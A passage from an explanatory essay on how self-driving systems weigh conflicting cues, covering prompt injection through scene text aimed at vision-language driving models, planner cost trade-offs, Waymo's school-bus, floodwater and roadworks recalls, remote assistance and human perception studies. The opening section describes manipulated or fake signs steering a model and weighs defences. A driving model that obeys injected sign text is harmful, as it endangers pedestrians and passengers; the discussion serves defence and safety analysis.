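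Alpamayo may soon matter commercially because Bolt has chosen it for at least 25,000 robotaxis built by Lucid, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*).

### Defences and their limits

A common proposal is to treat text in the scene as evidence and never as a command. A stop sign is a command, but its authority comes from the body that put it up, and the words are only evidence that the body did so. The vision-language model could output the text, the type of sign and its position, and other software could determine what each type of sign may change. For example, a recognised speed sign could change the speed limit the car follows. An unfamiliar message could make the car slow down or request remote assistance, but could not make it ignore a detected pedestrian.

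Burbano and colleagues consider two simpler defences inadequate. Accepting instructions only from authenticated sources would not work on a public street, where a vehicle has to respond to strangers, such as a road worker with a handwritten sign. Filtering out all text would remove the ability that makes these models useful. They argue that the system must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. That is a reasonable goal, but they did not test a system that does this.

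If unfamiliar text can only make the car more cautious, a malicious sign can't send it into a crowd. The sign could still stop the car, and the car might wait too long at a red light when a road worker is correctly waving it through. Text can also cause delay without containing an instruction. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns scene text that makes a robot's model reason for longer than it should. Emergency braking therefore shouldn't have to wait for a vision-language model.

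A separate collision check is the strongest protection against the failures in the CHAI driving tests. Software that uses lidar or radar to find objects in the car's path would have detected the second robotic car regardless of the sign, provided that the vision-language model could not overrule it. But the check only works when there is an object to detect. If a car accepts a false 80 km/h limit on an empty 30 km/h street, its trajectory may pass every collision check. If a child then runs out, the car needs 35 metres to stop instead of 5 metres, even when braking hard at 7 metres per second squared. The check also has to be independent of the sign reading, because a validation layer that receives the same false speed limit will approve the speed.

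Comparing sensors exposes decoys that differ physically from what they resemble, such as the moon, a projected image or an oversized picture, but not a false message on a physically normal sign, because neither lidar nor radar can read the text. If somebody changes the number on a real speed sign, every camera will read the same false number, and the lidar will correctly detect the sign. Adding more cameras and lidars would only increase the software's confidence in the false number.

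To catch that kind of deception, the software needs information about what the sign should show. A stored map can provide it for a permanent sign, and the speed of other traffic gives a rougher indication. A false temporary sign is harder to catch because the map would not be expected to show even a real one. Waymo says that because its map already covers the rest of the road, its computer can focus on new things such as a temporary stop sign. If somebody puts a convincing fake stop sign beside a quiet road, the car should probably stop, since it has no good evidence that the sign is false and the delay is short.

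## Choosing an action when cues or driving rules conflict

Stopping for a doubtful stop sign on a quiet road is an easy choice because it delays the vehicle by only a few seconds. The choice is harder when every available action could do harm or break a rule. A vehicle can then behave dangerously even if its sensors and detection software work correctly. Waymo filed three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026, over school buses, floodwater and roadworks. In each case, the software prioritized the wrong thing or responded too weakly to a hazard.

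### How a planner scores candidate paths

Planning software typically generates many candidate trajectories, discards those the car cannot physically follow, and gives each of the others a cost. The cost adds up penalties for things such as collision risk, breaking a traffic rule, harsh braking, delay and getting in another vehicle's way. Because the future is uncertain, the planner calculates the cost of a candidate a in each predicted future s and weights it by the probability of that future:

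expected cost(a) = Σ P(s) × cost(a, s)

The planner then chooses the candidate action with the lowest total expected cost. Suppose there is a 90% probability that a cyclist ahead will ride straight on and a 10% probability that the cyclist will swerve into the car's path. Overtaking at full speed has a cost of 0 if the cyclist rides straight on and 100 if the cyclist swerves, so its expected cost is 10. Slowing down first has a cost of 2 if the cyclist rides straight on and 5 if the cyclist swerves, so its expected cost is 2.3. The planner therefore slows down, even though the cyclist will probably ride straight on.

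A small change in one prediction can reverse the choice. Suppose a car has stopped facing a school bus with flashing red lights. Its planner charges 10 for passing the bus, 1 for the delay of waiting, and 20 for blocking a vehicle that should have priority, such as the bus itself. If q is the predicted probability that the car is in the bus's way, then:

cost of waiting = 1 + 20q

cost of driving on = 10

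Waiting has a lower penalty than driving past the bus as long as q is below 45%. If engineers update the prediction software and its estimate of q for this scene rises from 40% to 50%, the penalty for waiting rises from 9 to 11, and the car drives past the bus. The bus and its lights haven't changed, and the car has detected both correctly. The new software might predict traffic better on average, so a test of its overall accuracy could miss the problem.

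A planner that runs ten times a second also makes this choice 300 times during a 30-second wait for a bus. If each plan independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly favouring driving on, and one such plan were enough to set the car moving, the car would leave too early at 26% of such stops. In practice, successive errors are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Engineers can reduce the risk by penalising changes of plan, or by making the car stay stopped until it detects specific evidence that it can go. For a school bus, that evidence would be that the lights have gone off and the stop arm has folded back.

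### Weighted costs and ranked rules

With weighted penalties, as in the bus example, enough of one penalty can outweigh any other. Alternatively, an engineer can rank the rules. The planner then compares the candidates on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. If "do not pass a school bus with active signals" ranks above "do not block priority vehicles", the car stays where it is whether q is 40%, 50% or 100%.

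Raising the penalty for passing the bus from 10 to 1,000 would have the same effect here, since the penalty for waiting never exceeds 21. But this works only while the other penalties stay small. If each second of delay added a penalty of 1, the car would pass the bus after about 17 minutes.

That might even be the right outcome. If the bus has broken down with its lights stuck on, a car with strictly ranked rules will wait until somebody intervenes. Strict ranking also gives too much importance to tiny differences at the top of the list. If avoiding collisions ranks first, and two paths have estimated collision risks of 1.00 and 1.01 in a million, the planner must take the first path even if it requires a long detour. No prediction is accurate enough for that difference to mean anything. Engineers so have to treat small differences as ties, and deciding what counts as small is a judgement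 much like choosing a weight.

It probably makes sense to rank the few rules that a car should almost never break, use weights for matters such as comfort and delay, and write explicit exceptions for cases like the broken-down bus. None of these methods helps if the software fails to recognise that a rule applies.

### The school-bus recall

When a school bus in Texas stops and displays its stop signals, other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo taxi's encounter with a school bus in Atlanta. The taxi came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped at first, but according to NHTSA, it then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side.

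Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, describes a fault much like the bus example above. Waymo's software had long included features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

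Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. This was the earliest event that Waymo later traced to the fault. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal release schedule. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

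Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles before it filed the recall. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars can stay on the road. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file it on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

The remedy in effect reversed the software's priorities, so that staying stopped for a school bus with active signals now ranks above clearing the way. Waymo's description of the remedy does not mention undoing the change to the prediction software. Leaving that change in place would be reasonable, because with the right ranking a wrong prediction about the bus can no longer set the car moving, although it could still affect other decisions.

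Waymo also pointed out that its sensors could still detect pedestrians while a car was passing a bus. This is only partly reassuring, because a child who steps out from in front of the bus may be hidden until the last moment. That risk is a good reason to make traffic stop.

The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses and asked the company to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether Waymo would comply. Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

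### The wrong answer in Austin

Less than six weeks later, on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, making the same error through a different sequence of events. The empty car was travelling east on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road, at about 7:55 a.m. A westbound bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next.

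The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, whose human agents advise the vehicle without steering it, with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human-driven car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

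The ranking that Waymo had introduced in November could not prevent this, because the rule to stay stopped for active signals no longer applies once the software treats the signals as inactive. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave the wrong answer. The question's wording may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to explain the criteria its software or a remote agent could use to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus.

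### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six further violations.

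Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that Waymo also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

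Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so it did not end the problem, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the incidents happened in those nine weeks and 60% afterwards. If the later incidents were spread over the roughly 35 school weeks up to November 2026, the weekly number fell by about 60%. If they all happened by mid-March, within about 14 school weeks, it barely changed. The dates of the incidents would show whether the fix helped, as would the number of times the cars met a stopped bus, which NHTSA has requested.

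Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period since March includes the summer holidays and a car is cited only if somebody records the violation. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depended on witnesses. He argued that Waymo had twice failed to fix the problem. He suggested that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or kept the cars away from school buses by using the bus-tracking apps available to parents. Either measure would have reduced the danger before engineers had found every cause.

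### Roadworks and floodwater

The roadworks recall involved both missed cues and bad priorities. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, covers 3,871 vehicles that can drive on freeways without a driver. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

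On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered a freeway construction zone. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The second cause could arise when traffic ahead brakes and the planner searches for space, since a closed lane is often empty. Cones on a fast road stand far enough apart for a car to fit between them, so a path through the gap may pass every collision check. Only a high penalty for entering a closed lane would rule out that path. The danger is also hard to see from the entrance, because the workers and machines may be several hundred metres further on.

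Waymo stopped the affected freeway service again and began updating the software on 16 June. According to its revised filing of 2 July, freeway service resumed from 25 June and all the vehicles had the update by 29 June. The update helps cars recognise construction zones better, gives those zones more priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks in advance and allow more remote assistance if a car enters a construction zone. Cars on ordinary streets kept operating throughout, according to WTVD's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

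On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross. It detected that the water might be too deep, but it only slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow but not stop for such water. Waymo does not explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision.

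Slowing down for water of unknown depth is useful only before the car reaches it. Suppose stopping carries a penalty of 5 whatever the depth, while driving in slowly carries a penalty of 1 if the water is shallow and 80 if it is deep. Stopping is then better than driving in slowly whenever the probability of deep water exceeds about 5%. Slowing early helps because it lets the car decide later. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared needs 80 metres to stop. At 20 mph it needs 20 metres, so it can get much closer and collect better evidence about the depth. If the evidence is still unclear at 20 metres, the car should stop.

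On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. The Austin school district had requested a similar restriction for school hours. This kind of restriction reduces service, but it works even if nobody yet knows how to correct the planner.

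### Remote assistance as a scarce cue

A remote agent's answer is another cue that can be wrong, late or missing. Waymo described its system in a letter of 17 February 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The car starts each exchange when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed alone. An agent might check whether the car is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question itself before one arrives.

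Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. Whether this is enough depends on how often cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose that figure. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can go beyond giving advice and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

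On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many did this at once that a backlog formed.

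The first hours of the power cut went fairly smoothly. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that problems grew as it continued into the evening (The Voice of San Francisco). City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Frances Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

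Such a backlog can grow quickly. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute for ten minutes, 600 will be waiting at the end, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes. The same team might have plenty of spare capacity on a normal day, when cars meet unusual situations at different times, but in a power cut hundreds of cars face the same situation at once.

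Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reported that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At least three Waymo cars directly obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority.

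Each car stopped as a precaution, but so many stopped cars created a hazard. A planner that accounts for only its own car's delay will underestimate the harm of stopping in a junction when an ambulance is stuck three cars back. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to move them in the right order. That is difficult if the software and the agents treat each car separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls did not appear to be a software failure in the cars and called them an "operational management failure". The distinction seems too sharp, since Waymo's remedy was partly a software change.

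That change gives every car information about regional power cuts, so one reliable report to the whole fleet can replace thousands of separate requests for confirmation. A signal that looks dark might have lost power, or the camera might have failed to detect a lit lamp. A report that the district has no electricity makes a power loss much more likely, so the car has less need to request confirmation.

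The car also needs a safe default for when it gets no answer. At a dark traffic signal, it can edge forward as it would at a four-way stop, or move clear of the junction if it cannot find a gap. At a school bus, it should stay where it is, so a single time limit would not suit both situations.

### When the car should overrule a human

Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, and its letter to Markey gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances. The incident suggests a gap in the checks, though one case does not show that the cars never reject bad advice. The agent in Austin gave the car false information rather than a path that would hit something, and the path past the bus may well have been clear. A collision check would not catch that error,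 just as it would not catch a false speed limit on an empty street.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks strong. The agent was in Michigan. Waymo's median one-way delay for its American centres is about 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms were out from before the question until after the car moved.

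Bayes' rule gives a better way to treat the answer. Suppose the car's own software is 90% sure that the bus has active signals, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

The agent is now probably right, but the probability is not high enough to justify driving on. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as harmful as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait whenever the probability of active signals is above about 1%. Agents would have to be wrong less than once in 900 answers to bring it below that level. If the car's initial estimate had been only 5%, the same "No" would lower the probability to 0.1%, and the car could go. Human advice is therefore still useful when it confirms what the car already estimates to be likely. Nobody has published the Austin car's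 initial estimate.

Even this calculation may overstate the reliability of the agent's answer, because an agent viewing the car's camera images may make the same error as the car. Other traffic can also mislead both. In Austin, four drivers passed the bus before the agent replied, which could have suggested that the bus's signals were off. The NTSB has not said whether this influenced the answer.

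As with text on signs, the car should need little evidence to act on an answer that makes it more cautious, but more to act on one that removes a reason for stopping. A clear detection of an extended stop arm, flashing red lights or a child near the road should be enough to overrule an answer of the second kind, as should any relevant change since the agent last saw the scene. The time and place can also provide evidence. For example, a large yellow vehicle that stops on a bus route just before eight on a school morning is probably picking up children. Live tracking data from the school district would be especially valuable because it does not depend on the car's cameras.

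If the conflict remains, the car can separately ask a second agent whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing or its arm is out. Two agents who each make independent errors 2% of the time would both be wrong once in 2,500 cases, though agents who share the same poor image will do worse. Second opinions take agents' time, and asking for one at every dark signal in San Francisco would have made the backlog longer. Waymo would do better to reserve them for decisions such as passing a school bus, where a wrong "yes, go" could kill a child and the car can safely wait for the answer.

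## How human drivers weigh the same cues

At least four of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin had human drivers. Human drivers receive many of the same cues as an automated vehicle, and they weigh them very well in some tasks and badly in others.

### Combining sight with touch and hearing

In simple laboratory tasks, people combine measurements much as sensor fusion does. In 2002, two vision scientists at Berkeley asked four people to judge the height of a simulated bar about 55 mm tall. The participants saw the bar through stereo glasses and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. To make sight less reliable, the researchers added random depth errors to the dots that formed the image.

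The researchers first measured each sense alone. People could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height by touch, 4% by sight with a clear image, and 20% by sight with the noisiest image. If people weight each sense by the inverse of its variance, sight should supply about 82% of the judgement with the clear image and 15% with the noisiest. The researchers then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, a conflict that none of the four participants noticed. As the image got worse, the judgements shifted from sight towards touch, roughly as predicted. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was presented.

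Those conflicts were small, and both cues seemed to come from the same bar. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues studied how people decide whether two cues belong together in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (2007). They played a burst of noise and showed a brief flash, each at one of five positions up to 10 degrees left or right of centre. The 19 students in the analysis reported where they saw the flash and heard the noise.

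Vision was accurate to about 2 degrees and hearing to about 9. If people always merged the two, the flash would get about 95% of the weight, and they would hear the noise almost exactly where they saw the flash. In fact, the flash pulled the noise only part of the way, and its influence weakened as the two moved apart. Körding and colleagues explained this with a model that first calculates the probability P that both cues share a cause, then uses it to weight two estimates:

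position of noise = P × (estimate from both cues) + (1 − P) × (estimate from hearing alone)

P depends on the gap between the cues, their precision, and how often the person expects such cues to belong together, which was 28% on average. With the average fitted values, P is about 39% when both cues seem to come from straight ahead and 8% when they seem to be 20 degrees apart, on opposite sides of centre. This model explained 97% of the variation in the answers, compared with 56% for one that always merges the cues. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of later work, also describes a gradual change from merging cues to separating them. A vehicle's 99% threshold is cruder because it gives full weight to a reading just inside it and ignores one just outside. Joint probabilistic data association is closer to the human method.

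Neither experiment shows that people weigh cues well when they drive. The participants sat still, judged one simple quantity at a time and risked nothing by being wrong. The results may apply to locating a siren, where an error of 9 degrees would misplace an ambulance 50 metres away by about 8 metres. But a driver who passes a 50 km/h sign in traffic moving at 70 km/h already knows both speeds well enough and has to decide which one to follow. Neither experiment tested that kind of decision.

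### Expecting other people to follow the rules

Drivers fill many gaps in what they see with expectations about the road and the people on it. At a junction, a driver with priority assumes that a car on the side road will give way. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) built this kind of assumption into a computer model of a driver. Without it, the model would treat every car in the next lane as likely to swerve and keep making needless evasive manoeuvres.

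The assumption becomes dangerous when somebody breaks the rules. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car unexpectedly crossed into the participant's lane. Most participants escaped by steering towards the lane the car had left when it cut across steeply, but most crashed when it came in at a shallower angle and headed straight for them. They typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to react after the other car began to turn.

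Schumann and colleagues' model crashed in 82% of runs of the head-on version. It kept predicting that the other car would probably return to its own lane, and its predictions of the car's path were too uncertain for it to find a safe way out. It could also compare only a limited number of plans. When it could compare ten times as many, it crashed in 52% of runs. The researchers had tuned the model by hand to fit this scenario, so the fit makes their explanation plausible but does not prove it.

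### Looking without registering

Drivers also miss things in plain view, and it is hard to measure how often they miss signs. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy* describes one expert who glanced at most road signs, some from a long way off, but a glance does not prove that a driver has taken in the sign. In roadside surveys, researchers stop drivers just after a sign and ask them to name it. Poor recall in these surveys is only weak evidence of unsafe driving, because a driver may have obeyed the sign and then forgotten it, or ignored it as irrelevant.

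Experiments with motorcycles give clearer results because drivers always need to respond to the hazard. *How your mindset can cause a traffic accident* (Jarrett, 2007) describes Steven Most and Robert Astur's test of whether drivers miss a hazard that does not match what they are looking for. In a simulator, 56 people drove through a town, following either the blue or the yellow arrows at each crossroads. At the tenth crossroads, a blue or yellow motorcycle swerved into their path. Among drivers following arrows of the other colour, 36% hit it, compared with 7% of those following arrows of the same colour. The drivers whose arrows did not match also braked 186 milliseconds later, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 2.6 metres.

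If the groups were equal in size, those percentages amount to about ten crashes in one group and two in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Few real drivers search for a single colour, but a driver looking for a street name or a gap between cars is also searching for something specific and could miss a motorcycle in the same way.

Investigators often say that a driver who pulled out in front of a motorcycle "looked but failed to see" it. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, argue that some of these drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it. In their simulator at the University of Nottingham, drivers came to a junction with one vehicle approaching from each side. The researchers first measured the distance at which each driver would pull out about half the time, then placed the vehicles at that distance. When the driver began to pull out,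 the screen went blank and the driver had to say what had been approaching.

In the last of their three studies, 16 of the 45 drivers failed to report a motorcycle and three failed to report a car. Eye-tracking glasses showed that 11 of those 16 had looked directly at the motorcycle, for about as long as at motorcycles they did report. When drivers looked at a motorcycle but failed to report it, they had turned their heads more often before pulling out, and an average of 2.2 seconds had passed since their last look at it, compared with 1.0 second when they reported it. A motorcycle at 30 mph travels 29 metres in 2.2 seconds.

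The link between head movements and forgetting needs confirmation because it comes from only 11 drivers. The study also does not show that forgetting made anyone pull out, since the researchers had chosen a gap that each driver would often accept anyway. But it does show that drivers can look at a hazard and still forget it. Tracking software has an advantage because it can keep an object on its list for a fixed time after the last detection, however much else is going on.

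### When drivers react to a conflict

Expectations also affect how quickly people react. An older approach assumed a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 seconds for the brake lights of the car ahead. But if that car is approaching a red light, the driver behind already expects it to slow down and may not react to the brake lights at all. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, therefore measure reaction time from the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectation. All four researchers worked at Waymo, which wants a human standard for judging its cars.

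One measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the driver gave to an event beforehand:

surprise = −log P(event)

With natural logarithms, an event with a 50% probability has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a 1% probability has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise builds up as the evidence continues, and the driver brakes or steers when the total reaches a threshold. A low threshold produces fast reactions but more unnecessary braking. Uber faced the same compromise when it delayed emergency braking by a second.

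To test the idea, Engström and colleagues analysed video and sensor data from 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes in the United States. All the drivers were unimpaired and watching the road. For each event, annotators marked when the surprising evidence began and when it became unmistakable, usually the moment when the image of the car ahead was growing by 0.05 radians a second. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line was:

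reaction time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The correlation was 0.55, so individual drivers still varied a lot. The researchers then used the formula to predict average reaction times in four earlier simulator studies.

| Ramp-up time (s) | Predicted reaction (s) | Measured reaction (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 2.6 | 1.87 | 2.18 |
| 2.9 | 2.02 | 1.82 |
| 3.6 | 2.36 | 3.16 |

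The formula predicts reaction times much better than a fixed 1.25 seconds does, though it underestimates the slowest reaction by 0.8 seconds. That study had only eight drivers, and its ramp-up time was well above the 2.2-second maximum in the data behind the formula.

People must mark the surprising moments by hand, which is slow and partly subjective. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, automated this step with a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Their software compares a vehicle's actual position with a prediction made a second or two earlier. They tested it on two events recorded by Waymo cars, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Surprise peaked clearly in both, but they had chosen these events because they were surprising, so the test does not show how often the measure would raise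 a false alarm. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) keeps the surprise threshold and adds the driver's emotions.

Waymo uses a model of a human driver to defend its cars' driving. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

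That is a large difference, and a computer may well brake sooner than a person can. But if the hypothetical human driver also starts at 17 mph, the comparison leaves out the most important decision, which is how fast to drive before a child appears. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might have expected a child to run out and slowed down earlier.

### How often people pass stopped school buses

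Among the tasks at which automated vehicles have failed, stopping for school buses has the best data on human drivers, because each bus has a driver who can count violations and there is no comparable observer at every flooded road or closed lane. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services (NASDPTS) organises a one-day count in most years. The bus drivers' form, reproduced in the Iowa Department of Education's *2025 School Bus Driver Survey* (2025), defines an illegal pass as a vehicle passing on either side while the bus is stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out.

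In the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes in one day, or about one for every two drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. These drivers made up 26.2% of the country's school-bus drivers, so NASDPTS scaled the count to about 213,800 a day, then multiplied by 180 school days to get more than 38.4 million a year. The estimates for the two previous years were 39.3 million and 45.2 million.

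The annual total is a rough estimate because participation is voluntary, one day's count is extrapolated to the whole year, and bus drivers have to watch the children while they count. Rates differ widely between states. In Washington, 3,419 drivers reported 960 passes in 2026, or 0.28 each (OSPI, *School Buses Are Back*). In Texas, buses were passed an average of 1.3 times on a single day in April 2024 (TexEdNews, *Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times*). The Texas figure is more relevant to Austin.

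Blad reported that by late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 illegal school-bus passes by Waymo cars and Atlanta's had recorded nine. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that he was confident they did better than human drivers. The public figures are not enough to check his comparison, because the survey of human drivers counts passes per bus rather than per encounter.

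Some invented but reasonable numbers show how much the comparison between human drivers and Waymo depends on how encounters are counted. Suppose a Texas bus makes 30 stops a day and five cars have to stop each time. Drivers then have 150 chances to pass illegally, and 1.3 illegal passes a day is a rate of 0.9%. With only two cars at each stop, the rate is 2.2%. Waymo's 32 passes over about 20 school weeks average 1.6 a week. If its cars had 2,000 encounters a week, the rate is 0.08%, far lower than either human rate. But if "encounter" includes any school bus nearby, and only one in ten had its stop signals on, the rate is 0.8%, about the same as the lower human rate.

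The two counts also miss different violations. Austin's bus cameras probably catch passes that a busy bus driver would overlook, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. Cities without cameras may miss many passes, which makes Waymo look better. Neither total distinguishes a car that passes as the stop arm opens from one that passes a child about to cross. A fair test would use the same cameras to count every vehicle that had to stop, human-driven or not, and record how many failed to.

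Human drivers and Waymo's cars could commit violations at the same rate and still pose different risks. Human violations come from millions of people with different habits, while Waymo's cars run the same software and can repeat one mistake across a whole city. A good update can also correct all the cars at once, which no public campaign can do for human drivers.

### Comparing people and machines task by task

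| Task | Human drivers | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Following an officer's gesture | Can usually work out what the officer wants, even from an unfamiliar gesture | Must detect the officer, judge who the gesture is for and interpret it |
| Rejecting an absurd sign | Know roughly what a road authority would put up | Need a map, a list of valid signs or a model with broad knowledge |
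| Learning from other cars | Gain useful warnings but may copy mistakes | Gain the same warnings and can copy the same mistakes |
| Watching every direction | Look one way at a time and may forget what they saw | Can watch all sides many times a second |
| Judging distance and closing speed | Infer both from an object's apparent size and growth | Can measure both directly with lidar and radar |

People do better at the first two tasks because they know why the cue is there. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, a driver understands that the officer has taken over from the signal, and can often tell from the officer's gaze which car the wave is for. A British driver would reject a 100 mph limit, but the cars in Thatcham's tests did not. A list of legal limits would catch that error, but engineers cannot list every odd sign in advance. Vision-language models may narrow this gap,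 if engineers can protect them from prompt injection.

Other cars' behaviour can help or mislead both human drivers and automated systems. If several drivers swerve at the same spot, something is probably in the road. But at a stopped school bus, each car that passes can make passing look acceptable to the next driver. Software that learns from human driving, or matches the speed of traffic, can pick up the same habits. Like a remote agent's answer, other cars' behaviour should not override a clear stop signal.

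The machine's advantage is clearest in measurement. Schumann and colleagues' model assumes that drivers infer distance from the angle an object fills in their view, and speed from how fast that angle grows. For a car straight ahead, the growth is roughly:

growth in radians per second = width × closing speed / distance²

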